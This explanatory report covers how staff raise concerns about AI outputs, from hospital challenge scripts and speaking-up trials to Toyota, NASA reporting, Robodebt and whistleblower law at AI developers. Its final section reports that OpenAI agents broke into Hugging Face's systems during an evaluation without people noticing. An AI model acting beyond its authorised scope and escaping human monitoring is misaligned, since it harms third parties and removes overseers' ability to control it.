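In AHRQ's example, an aide questions a colleague who is bringing a regular meal to a patient who has just had a tooth out. He tells the aide she is wrong because the menu card lists a "regular diet". She replies that the nurse has ordered soft food, and he takes the tray back to his supervisor. The card was out of date, so he had answered her concern by citing the information she was disputing. A doctor makes the same mistake by answering a nurse's concern about a patient with "but the score is low".

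Other scripts start gently and become firmer. LITFL's *Speaking Up*, a guide for clinicians, lists one called PACE: probe with a question, alert the person to the danger, challenge the plan, and take emergency action. A gentle start lets a senior colleague correct a mistake without losing face, but there may be no time for it in an emergency.

For a disputed AI output, the hospital in the opening example could give its nurses this script to use with the doctor.

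| Step | What the nurse says | What the doctor should do |
|---|---|---|
| First challenge | "The score says low risk, but he has become confused and he's sweating. I think the score is wrong. Please come and see him." | Come, or give a reason that doesn't rest on the score |
| Second challenge | "I'm still worried. If we had no score, would you come?" | Come, or answer that question |
| Action | "I'm starting close observation and calling the senior doctor. The nurse in charge knows." | Help, and leave both steps in place |

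The question in the second row is meant to make the doctor think about the patient without the software. In an emergency, the nurse should go straight to the third row. If the software is about to act by itself, for instance by changing the rate of a drug infusion, she should pause the software before discussing the concern. Nobody has tested this wording, so a hospital should try it in simulations before relying on it.

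### Trials of speaking-up training

It is uncertain whether training gets people to use such scripts. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) reports a randomised experiment with 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions. As part of a compulsory course, all of them took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up, 35 before a simulated operation and 36 after it. The simulation included three problems, one each from a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist. The workshop made no statistically significant difference to speaking up in any of the three cases.

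The trial could have missed a moderate benefit. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) reports that 25% of Raemer's participants spoke up to their fellow anaesthetist. With groups of this size, the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 56%, but a much smaller chance of detecting a rise to 40%.

Afterwards, the anaesthetists often said they had held back because they were unsure about the issue, respected the other person's experience or expected repercussions. They said that a set form of words and a second opinion helped them speak up.

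In *Simulation-Based Education to Train Learners to "Speak Up" in the Clinical Environment*, Oner and colleagues trained 34 maternity nurses in assertiveness, including the two-challenge rule, and 36 others in handing over patients. Each nurse later learned of a patient's abnormal vital signs in a simulation that she took to be a real case. On a five-point scale of speaking up, the assertiveness group averaged 2.00 and the handover group 1.65, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.10).

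The result depended on where the nurses worked. On the postnatal wards, trained nurses scored 1.97 and the others 1.25. On the labour ward, trained nurses scored 2.06 and the others 2.29. The training may have brought postnatal nurses up to roughly the level labour nurses had already reached. But even that level is low on a five-point scale, and the researchers were unsure whether the gain would matter to patients.

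*A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* followed respiratory therapy students at two Canadian colleges in 2022 and found that adding a computer simulation to ordinary teaching made little difference to whether students spoke up. In a later exercise, a senior anaesthetist kept trying to insert a breathing tube while the patient got worse. To succeed, a student had to challenge him clearly three times. 18 of the 23 students who had used the simulation succeeded (78%), compared with 19 of the 27 who had not (70%).

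The difference between the colleges was much larger. At one college 19 of 20 students succeeded, compared with 18 of 30 at the other. When the researchers asked why, they learned that an instructor at the first college encouraged students to challenge authority from the start of the course and practised it with them. This explanation came from informal conversations after the results were known, and the colleges may have differed in other ways.

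Some students returned months later for another exercise, in which a doctor took an arterial line out of a rubbish bin and carried on using it. Several students who seemed to be looking straight at him said nothing. They were busy checking a ventilator and insisted in the debriefing that they hadn't noticed, so more practice at challenging doctors would not have helped them. Almost all could explain the danger once someone pointed it out.

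### What successful training had in common

Training in specific ways to raise a concern seems to work better than general encouragement. In *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017), trainee anaesthetists who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than those who had received general teamwork training.

Repeated practice may also help staff speak up. In *Training novice anaesthesiology trainees to speak up for patient safety* (2019), the speaking-up scores of 22 trainees rose over a week of simulations, and an extra teaching session made no clear difference. But every trainee did the simulations, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the exercises.

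Support from senior staff may also help. O'Donovan and McAuliffe's review covers 14 attempts to improve psychological safety or speaking up in healthcare, with mixed results. In one, junior doctors watched senior doctors describe times they had struggled to be assertive as interns. The juniors' attitudes to challenging seniors improved, but their behaviour in exercises did not. In another, nurses watched their senior staff say that they expected and supported speaking up, then drew up plans for doing it. They improved on a survey and on lists of their own behaviour, while a comparison group did not.

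Part of that contrast may come from how the researchers measured success, since people can report speaking up more without doing so. In *The effectiveness of assertiveness communication training programs for healthcare professionals and students*, Omura, Maguire and Levett-Jones (2017) judged such training effective for nurses and medical trainees, but found no study of its direct effect on patients. People can also become more willing to speak up without feeling any safer. In a trial in Swiss operating theatres by Stutz and colleagues, described in *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, neither simulation nor video training raised psychological safety, though the simulation group reported more willingness to speak up.

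The clearest result came from changing what the senior person said. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), 55 medical students learned to seal tissue with heat before cutting it. Each then assisted a surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon told a randomly chosen half that their opinions mattered, and told the rest to do as he said and save their questions for next time. He later told every student to cut without sealing first. Of the 28 encouraged students, 23 (82%) questioned him instead of cutting, compared with 8 of the 27 discouraged students (30%).

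The trial had no neutral surgeon for comparison, so encouragement may have helped a good deal, or discouragement may have caused most of the difference. The mistake was also obvious to anyone who remembered the lesson. Even so, a few sentences from a surgeon made a difference of 52 percentage points, far larger than any effect in the trials of training juniors. A hospital that plans to teach its nurses to dispute scores should spend some of that time training the doctors they will call.

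An organisation can also build opportunities to speak up into routine work. *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* reports that after operating teams introduced structured briefings during surgery, scrub technicians, anaesthesia staff and circulating staff found it easier to speak up. Trainee surgeons, who had already found it easy, reported no change. These were the staff's own ratings, and because the study compared periods before and after the change, other developments could have contributed. A ward could similarly use its handover to ask every nurse which AI score they trust least.

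### Leaders who invite and credit contributions

The encouraging surgeon showed what Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, call leader inclusiveness, meaning words and actions that invite and appreciate others' contributions. They surveyed staff in 23 newborn intensive care units running projects to improve care. Staff of higher professional status tended to feel safer, but status mattered less where leaders were more inclusive. Staff who felt safer were also more engaged in the projects, which helped explain the link between inclusive leadership and engagement.

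The survey relied on ratings from staff, as most of this research does, and measured engagement in projects rather than challenges to a senior colleague. It is weaker evidence than the trial with the surgeon that a leader's words cause people to object, but stronger evidence that inclusive leadership matters in real teams.

Inviting concerns should mainly reduce staff's fear of speaking up. Giving them credit for their concerns should reduce the feeling that speaking up is pointless, because it shows a nurse that her last concern changed something. A manager who asks for concerns every Monday but never reports what happened to them should reduce the fear but not the feeling of pointlessness.

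### The first minutes after a challenge

A manager's first reaction affects whether the nurse calls again. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a study by Dufresne of anaesthesia teams discussing a simulated emergency. Teams felt less safe when the discussion leader made negative judgements, or when the leader mixed opinions evenly with questions in the first ten minutes. The reviewers conclude that leaders should avoid judging performance early. Pope quotes NASA research in which flight crews who often acknowledged one another's remarks made fewer errors. The acknowledgements may not have reduced the errors, since good crews may simply do both, but acknowledging a remark takes almost no effort.

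After someone challenges an output, the manager should:

- Keep the safer option in place until someone has checked.
- Repeat the concern back, so that both people know what the dispute is about.
- Ask what the person saw before offering an opinion.
- Look at evidence that the system did not use, such as the patient.
- Decide, or say who will decide and by when.
- Thank the person, and report the fault even if the immediate problem is over.

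If staff follow the 9% threshold, most of their challenges will turn out to be mistaken, so managers most need a good response to mistaken challenges. The manager should say that the output was right and explain why. For example, she might tell a nurse, "He's confused because of the sedative, so the score was right. New confusion is still a good reason to call me." The nurse won't get better at judging cases if she is falsely praised, and she will wait longer to call next time if the manager sighs. If the nurse called without examining the patient, the manager can raise that privately, as just culture rules allow.

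The manager should also ask what misled her. If three nurses misread the same display in a month, the display probably needs changing.

### Toyota's cord

Toyota built a guaranteed response into its assembly lines. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, which sounds a chime and lights up the location on an overhead board. A team leader then comes to help while the line keeps moving. If they solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that worker's section, often within about a minute, the leader cancels the signal. Otherwise the line stops.

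Pulling the cord is therefore mainly a request for help, and the worker doesn't have to prove that the problem justifies a stoppage. The line stops unless someone responds, whereas in most organisations a disputed AI output stands if nobody responds. Stopping by default may be the most useful part of the design to copy for AI.

The best evidence comes from a factory in Fremont, California, that General Motors closed and then reopened with Toyota in 1984 as NUMMI. Most of its workers had worked at the old plant. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) reported 45 assembly defects per 100 cars at NUMMI, the same as at a Toyota plant in Japan, compared with 135 at a General Motors plant in Massachusetts. NUMMI took 19 hours to assemble a car and the Massachusetts plant took 31, so letting workers stop the line had not made NUMMI slow.

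The comparison can't show how much the cord contributed, because Toyota also reorganised workers into small teams, retrained them and gave them more secure jobs. A worker who expects to keep her job has less reason to hide a defect, with or without a cord. The cord also works only if a leader is nearby and free to come. Similarly, a hospital that gives nurses a button for disputing scores needs a doctor with time to answer.

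### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Pulling a cord deals with the problem in front of the worker but does not warn people elsewhere. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

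The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded by inviting pilots to report such incidents. Many were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can now report to its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts may phone a reporter for details. They then remove the names from the report and send the identifying slip back to the reporter. NASA can therefore ask follow-up questions, which an anonymous form would not allow, and keeps no names on file for an employer to find later.

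People who report incidents also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if she reported the incident to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence.

The system has received around two million reports, which is good evidence that confidentiality and limited immunity get people to report. According to Pope, a 1981 NASA study of the reports found that the most common problem was a failure to pass on information.

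It is harder to show that the system prevents accidents. Flying became much safer over the same decades for many reasons, including better aircraft. People choose what to report, so the number of reports about a problem does not show how common it is. Some people may report mainly to get the immunity. NASA can alert the FAA and the airlines to a hazard but can't make them fix it. Pope noted that accidents since 1981 showed that the communication problem persisted after it was recognised.

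A hospital could similarly promise not to discipline a nurse who followed a wrong score, provided she reports it within ten days and did not knowingly ignore a patient in danger. Without such a promise she has good reason to keep quiet, because her report would reveal her own mistake as well as the software's.

Removing names from reports protects staff less inside one hospital, where everyone may know who was on duty. A scheme covering every hospital that uses the same software would protect them better and would also warn the other hospitals, whose software may have the same fault.

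### An escalation route for AI outputs

An organisation that uses AI needs something like the cord for urgent disputes and something like NASA's system for recurring faults. The table sets out a route for a hospital. Its deadlines are suggestions, and each should be shorter than the time in which the error could do serious harm.

| What staff flag | Who receives it | Deadline for an answer | If nobody answers in time |
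|---|---|---|---|
| An output that could harm someone now | The doctor on call | 10 minutes | The extra care continues, and the flag goes to the senior doctor |
| A fault that may affect many cases | The safety lead on duty | 1 hour | The nurse in charge stops using the software for those cases |
| A wrong output with no immediate danger | A review team | 2 working days | The flag goes to the safety director |
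| A manager, a target or the route itself | A named person outside the management line | 2 working days | The flag goes to a board member |

The last column borrows Toyota's principle that the machine should not carry on by default when nobody responds to a concern. An unanswered flag escalates automatically, so the nurse doesn't have to chase anyone or decide whether to annoy them. While the safety lead investigates a suspected fault, the people with authority to stop the whole system can still do so.

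The form should be short and ask what harm could follow and how soon. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) cites a study by Romney and colleagues of 555 suggestions and concerns that employees raised over four years. The organisation acted on 83.1% of those it treated as urgent, compared with 71.1% on average. Urgent matters may simply have had more obvious solutions, but a reviewer who can't tell that a flag is urgent is unlikely to treat it that way.

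When a nurse flags an AI output, the hospital should immediately tell her who is handling the flag and when she will get an answer. The answer should cover what the reviewer checked, whether the output was wrong, and what will change by what date. "No fault found" is an acceptable answer if it comes with a reason, and she should be able to ask once for a different reviewer. If the hospital promises a correction, the reviewer should close the case only after running the same patient's data through the corrected software.

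Her colleagues also need to know, since people judge whether speaking up is worthwhile partly by what happened when others did. An anonymous monthly list of flags and their results would take an hour or two to prepare.

A route around a bad manager is useless if staff feel disloyal when they take it. Detert and Edmondson found that many employees believe they should never go over their boss's head. The hospital can spare them the decision by automatically sending a copy of every flag to someone outside the department. Managers then can't suppress a complaint, and staff don't have to accuse a manager of anything to get it heard. The person who receives the copies should not be anyone who bought the software or promised savings from it.

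### When flags outnumber answers

An organisation that promises to answer concerns by a deadline needs enough reviewers to meet it. Suppose two reviewers each spend six hours a day on flags, and each flag takes 20 minutes. Together they clear 36 flags a day. If staff send 60, then 24 go unanswered.

After five working days the backlog contains 120 flags, so a nurse who sends one then will wait more than three days if the team works through them in order. After four weeks it contains 480, and the wait is more than 13 working days. By then the patient will have gone home or died, and the nurse will have learned that flagging is futile.

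Some staff will stop sending flags. If flags fall to 36 a day, the backlog stops growing and the team appears to be coping, although the software is no better. At the National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents. A manager who sets a target for fewer flags would create the same incentive not to report. The age of the oldest unanswered flag is a better figure to watch than the number of flags.

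The simplest remedy is to hire more reviewers. Sixty flags take 20 hours to review, so three reviewers would fall slightly short. Four could clear 72 flags, which leaves some room for busy days.

Sorting the flags first would help a hospital that can't afford that. Suppose 15 of the 60 are serious. If the team answers flags in the order they arrive and drops the rest each evening, it will reach about nine of the serious ones. If it first spends two minutes reading each flag, the reading will take two hours and leave time for 30 full reviews, enough for all 15 serious flags and 15 others. The other 30 people get a brief reply saying that someone read their flag and judged it minor. Even if the quick reading misses three of the serious flags, the team will probably still reach 13 of the 15.

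Many flags will also describe the same fault, and one investigation can answer all of them.

Some organisations will want AI to sort the flags. Tamme and Levin propose a randomised trial with about 2,000 consultants, comparing no structured listening, human-led surveys, and weekly conversations with an AI agent. They suspect AI may gather more usable suggestions but leave employees feeling less heard. There are no results yet. When the flags concern an AI system, the sorting software may also miss the same problems as that system, so a person should read at least a sample of the flags it marks as minor.

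If none of this is enough, the hospital should use the scoring software less. If staff flag one output in a hundred, a team that can answer 36 flags a day can support 3,600 outputs a day. If the software produces 6,000, the hospital is producing more outputs than it can supervise.

### Robodebt

In Australia, staff warned about a faulty automated system for years before the government stopped it. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used simple automation, with no machine learning, to demand that people repay welfare debts that many of them did not owe. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

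The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported each fortnight while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the system could divide the annual income evenly over the period of employment in the tax record, often all 26 fortnights of the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Averaging her A$26,000 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. To prove she hadn't, she might have to find payslips from several years earlier. Before the scheme, compliance officers often got such records from employers on their own.

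When a Federal Court judge approved a class action settlement in 2021, he said that unlawful debts of at least A$1.76 billion had been claimed from about 433,000 people.

The Commission's report describes repeated warnings. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention the legal problem. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, wrote to the head of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, about the false debts the scheme was creating. Other frontline staff raised similar concerns with their managers. Averaging continued for more than two and a half years after Taylor wrote.

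Warnings from outside had no more effect at first. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, decided that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and because such decisions were not published, few people learned of it. In 2018 a law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that also cast doubt on the scheme's legality, and the department never had it finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that the practice was unlawful.

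Taylor and her colleagues had noticed the error, judged it serious and dared to report it. The process failed at the last of the five steps from a wrong output to its correction, when the people who could have stopped the scheme did not. More psychological safety in Taylor's team would have changed little. It might have helped among senior officials, since the Commission criticised them for failing to give ministers frank advice. We can't tell from the report how many frontline staff saw the same problem and kept quiet.

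A rule that a system cannot run until concerns about it are answered would have been a better defence than another invitation to staff to speak up. If the departments had been unable to raise debts until someone answered the lawyers' objection in writing, they would have had to change their plans or ask parliament to change the law before the scheme began.

Such a rule needs someone outside the organisation to enforce it, because the people bound by it may want the scheme to continue. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, investigated in 2017, but the Commission found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman. An outside reviewer therefore has to be able to demand the original documents and hear directly from staff like Taylor.

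## Escalation inside companies that develop AI

Colleen Taylor's department could have stopped Robodebt without losing its source of income. A researcher at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable AI models, may be asking her employer to delay a product it depends on for income while its rivals carry on.

### When the concern is about the company's own model

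The harm from an unsafe model falls mostly on people outside the company, so the company has less reason to stop than the public would want. Suppose the company would lose 20 units from a needless one-month delay, and releasing an unsafe model would do 1,000 units of harm, 50 of them to the company. If the company counts all the harm, it should delay the release once the chance that the model is unsafe exceeds 20/(20 + 1,000), or about 2%. If it counts only its own losses, it will delay only when the chance exceeds 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%. Managers who count only the company's losses will therefore overrule a researcher who rightly objects to a 10% chance that the model is unsafe.

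Competition widens the gap, because a delay that also loses customers to a rival might cost the company 60 instead of 20, which would raise its threshold to about 55%. Managers can also argue that a rival's model would do the same harm anyway. That may sometimes be true, but every competitor can say it about the others. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

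Staff often own shares in the company, so a delay can cost them money too. They also have fewer people to ask when they have doubts. A nurse who doubts a score can ask another doctor, but only a handful of colleagues may understand an unreleased model. A confidentiality agreement can stop a researcher from consulting anyone else.

*Call on AI Companies*, a campaign appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, argues that many risks are visible only to people with internal access. It cites figures from the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, where three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to solve the problem inside their organisation. Those figures cover only people whose tips succeeded, so they can't show how many others gave up after reporting internally or never reported internally at all.

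### The "right to warn"

In May 2024 OpenAI faced criticism for making departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticise the company) to keep equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, had refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. The company backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The Information reports that OpenAI has since removed the policy.

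OpenAI says it had already introduced a 24-hour anonymous reporting line in April 2024. An employee could therefore report a concern without giving her name, but the company's exit terms at the time threatened her savings if she later repeated the concern in public.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because these mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. The letter asked companies to:

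- drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

A month later, whistleblowers complained to the SEC. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which summarises a Washington Post report, says they objected to agreements that could have penalised workers for raising concerns with federal regulators. The agreements also made workers give up their right to whistleblower awards, according to the complaint.

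OpenAI (2024) published its policy on raising concerns in October of that year. Companies and lawmakers have since made some progress towards anonymous reporting and less restrictive contracts. They have done much less to protect people who go public, and laws can do little to create a culture of open criticism.

Disputes about retaliation have continued. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for whistleblower protection, argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that the remaining staff will notice.

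Some staff speak publicly. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, called him "correct" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports that Anthropic promised in response to keep testing its models aggressively and that it said it was interested in working with the industry on the pace of releases.

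Hubinger's post is some evidence that staff at Anthropic don't generally fear speaking up, but one scientist can't represent all of them. It may also be easier to warn about the whole industry than to object to a launch that close colleagues have worked on for months.

### Who receives a concern and who can stop the work

Of the three companies, OpenAI has published the fullest policy on raising concerns. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), calls it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI, a Berlin group that supports whistleblowers, had given OpenAI's leaders detailed comments on the earlier version, so it was partly judging its own advice.

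The table compares the three companies. The middle column comes from their frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities, which are separate from their whistleblowing policies.

| Company | Who receives a concern | Who decides whether to pause or release | Promise against retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Colleagues in ordinary discussion, an anonymous line, or government agencies | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse them (2025 framework) | A published ban on harassment and retaliation |
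| Anthropic | Three internal channels | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the framework (2024 version) | Published for breaches of its own framework; wider terms described in a survey |
| Google DeepMind | No published policy as of January 2026 | Internal councils approve the response to a dangerous capability (2025 framework) | None published |

The whistleblowing policy OpenAI adopted in January 2026 treats AI safety concerns separately from misconduct, and has a section on how the company handles each. The separation matters because staff often raise safety concerns without accusing anyone. A researcher who thinks a test missed something may hesitate to use a form with a field for the wrongdoer's name.

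Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025 but planned to share more, according to *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Anthropic told the institute about its rules on confidentiality, external reporting and retaliation. AIWI reports that by January 2026 Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework in the table. Employees with other concerns would have less public information to rely on.

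All three frameworks leave the decision with senior people, so a researcher can escalate a concern about a training run or a release but has no written authority to override the plan. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety framework. Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026 and, according to Semafor, will no longer pause for inadequate safeguards if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. A researcher who wants a pause may now have to argue about how far ahead the company is, which she is unlikely to know.

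A company could give staff more authority with little downside by separating short pauses from long ones. Suppose a six-hour pause in training does 1 unit of harm and continuing a dangerous run does 200. Pausing is then worthwhile above a 0.5% chance of danger, and it would be reasonable to let any engineer working on the run do it. Senior people would decide whether a pause should last for weeks. A release should have a stricter default than a training run, because a company can restart a run but may not be able to undo what people have done with a released model. The company could hold every release until someone has answered all open safety concerns in writing.

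### California's SB 53

The law now requires some companies to have an internal channel. The table sets out what four measures offer the person who reports.

| Measure | Whom it protects | What they may report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees, but only safety-related staff if no law has been broken | Breaches of the Act, and catastrophic risks | In force since 1 January 2026 |
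| EU whistleblower law | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Breaches of the AI Act | Covers the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody, since its whistleblower section was removed | Nothing | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of law, security lapses and serious dangers | Pending in Congress |

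SB 53 applies its strictest duties to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must let certain employees report dangers anonymously. Every month it must tell anyone who makes a report how its investigation is going and what it has done. At least once a quarter it must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

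These duties require the company to answer the employee, so they address the belief that speaking up is futile as well as the fear of doing so. But the required pace is slow for an industry that can release a model within weeks. If an engineer reports a concern on 1 June about a model due for release on 20 June, the company can lawfully wait until July to update her, and the directors may learn of the concern well after the launch.

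The Act protects only "covered employees" when they report a danger that breaks no law. These are the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, notes that this could include everyone who works on information security or only a small part of the safety team. A court may have to decide. All employees can report breaches of the Act itself, such as a false statement about a model's risks, under California's general whistleblower law.

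Contractors have no such protection, although companies often hire them to evaluate safety and to attack models in search of weaknesses. Late amendments removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. An expert panel convened by Governor Newsom had recommended covering employees, contractors and third parties, the San Francisco Public Press reported.

The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must involve expert help with biological or similar weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall short. Unlike the nurse in the earlier examples, who may call a doctor because of an unexplained worry, the researcher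 needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a risk of this size.

An employee needs less certainty to use the internal channel, which requires only good faith. LawAI points out that she can therefore properly file an anonymous report that falls short of "reasonable cause", but has no claim under this part of the Act if the company then works out who she is and punishes her. Few people know about any one problem, so the company may well be able to identify her, and the Act does not explicitly forbid it from trying.

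An employee who qualifies has a fairly strong case in court. The rules of proof resemble those in the Right to Override Act. Once she shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company has to justify it. A judge can quickly order temporary relief and must consider whether the punishment would frighten her colleagues. Fines offer weaker protection, since LawAI puts the maximum for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for failing to publish a required document.

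*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the Act with recognising that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights. The larger gap may be outside the company. LawAI found that the attorney general, who can receive these reports, has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that the state's emergency office has no clear power to make a company change course. The Act does not explicitly protect an employee who goes public instead, even if the danger is imminent.

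### Europe, New York and Congress

European law's strengths are almost the opposite of SB 53's. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. According to the explainer site artificialintelligenceact.eu, the directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees. Unlike SB 53, it also protects some people who go public, for instance when the authorities have not acted in time. But the report must concern a breach of the law, so the directive may not protect someone who reports a danger that the AI Act does not address.

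The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, can act on reports it receives. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

It also has a reporting tool with deadlines, described in eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Each EU country applies the directive through its own law, and some may be late to extend it to AI. The directive will probably help staff employed in Europe more than those in San Francisco, where much of the model training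 takes place.

New York's original RAISE Act protected employees and contractors who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March 2026 removed these protections, along with a requirement for a yearly outside audit and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The loss of protection may be smaller than it looks, because New York's general whistleblower law, which LawAI describes as broader than California's, covers contractors and protects people who report serious danger to even one person.

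New York's RAISE Act requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These duties fall on the company, so they help only after someone inside has recognised the incident and told the people who file the report.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate in May 2025. Sayidali and colleagues think its most important feature is that it would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent,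 but it remains pending, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Supporters want changes too. AIWI proposes barring companies from discouraging reports through confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements, and letting courts act quickly against retaliation. It also proposes protecting people who go public when other routes have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. This is close to what the 2024 letter asked for.

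Other proposals would let the government stop a company's AI development if the company does not do so itself. The Frontier Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain ways to suspend or shut down advanced systems.

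Anthropic has circulated its own bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would protect whistleblowers and require registered outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. Only the department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The bill would also override some state laws on AI, so its value to staff would depend partly on which state protections survived.

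### How word travelled in the 2026 incidents

Three incidents in 2026 offer some evidence of how quickly a serious problem reaches people who can act on it. The best documented is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without constant supervision, broke into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI security evaluation from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

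WLRN reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, who have proposed a bill on AI agents, cite the breach as an example of AI systems launching attacks without people noticing or intervening. If that is what happened, the process failed at the first of the five steps from a wrong output to its correction. In that case, better monitoring would have helped, but a promise not to punish staff would have changed little. Nothing in the dates suggests that employees were afraid to speak up.

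Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the breach and warned a government body. SB 53 would have done so only if the employee worked on such risks and had reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe. An autonomous cyberattack is on the Act's list, but a break-in at one company may do far less than $1 billion of damage.

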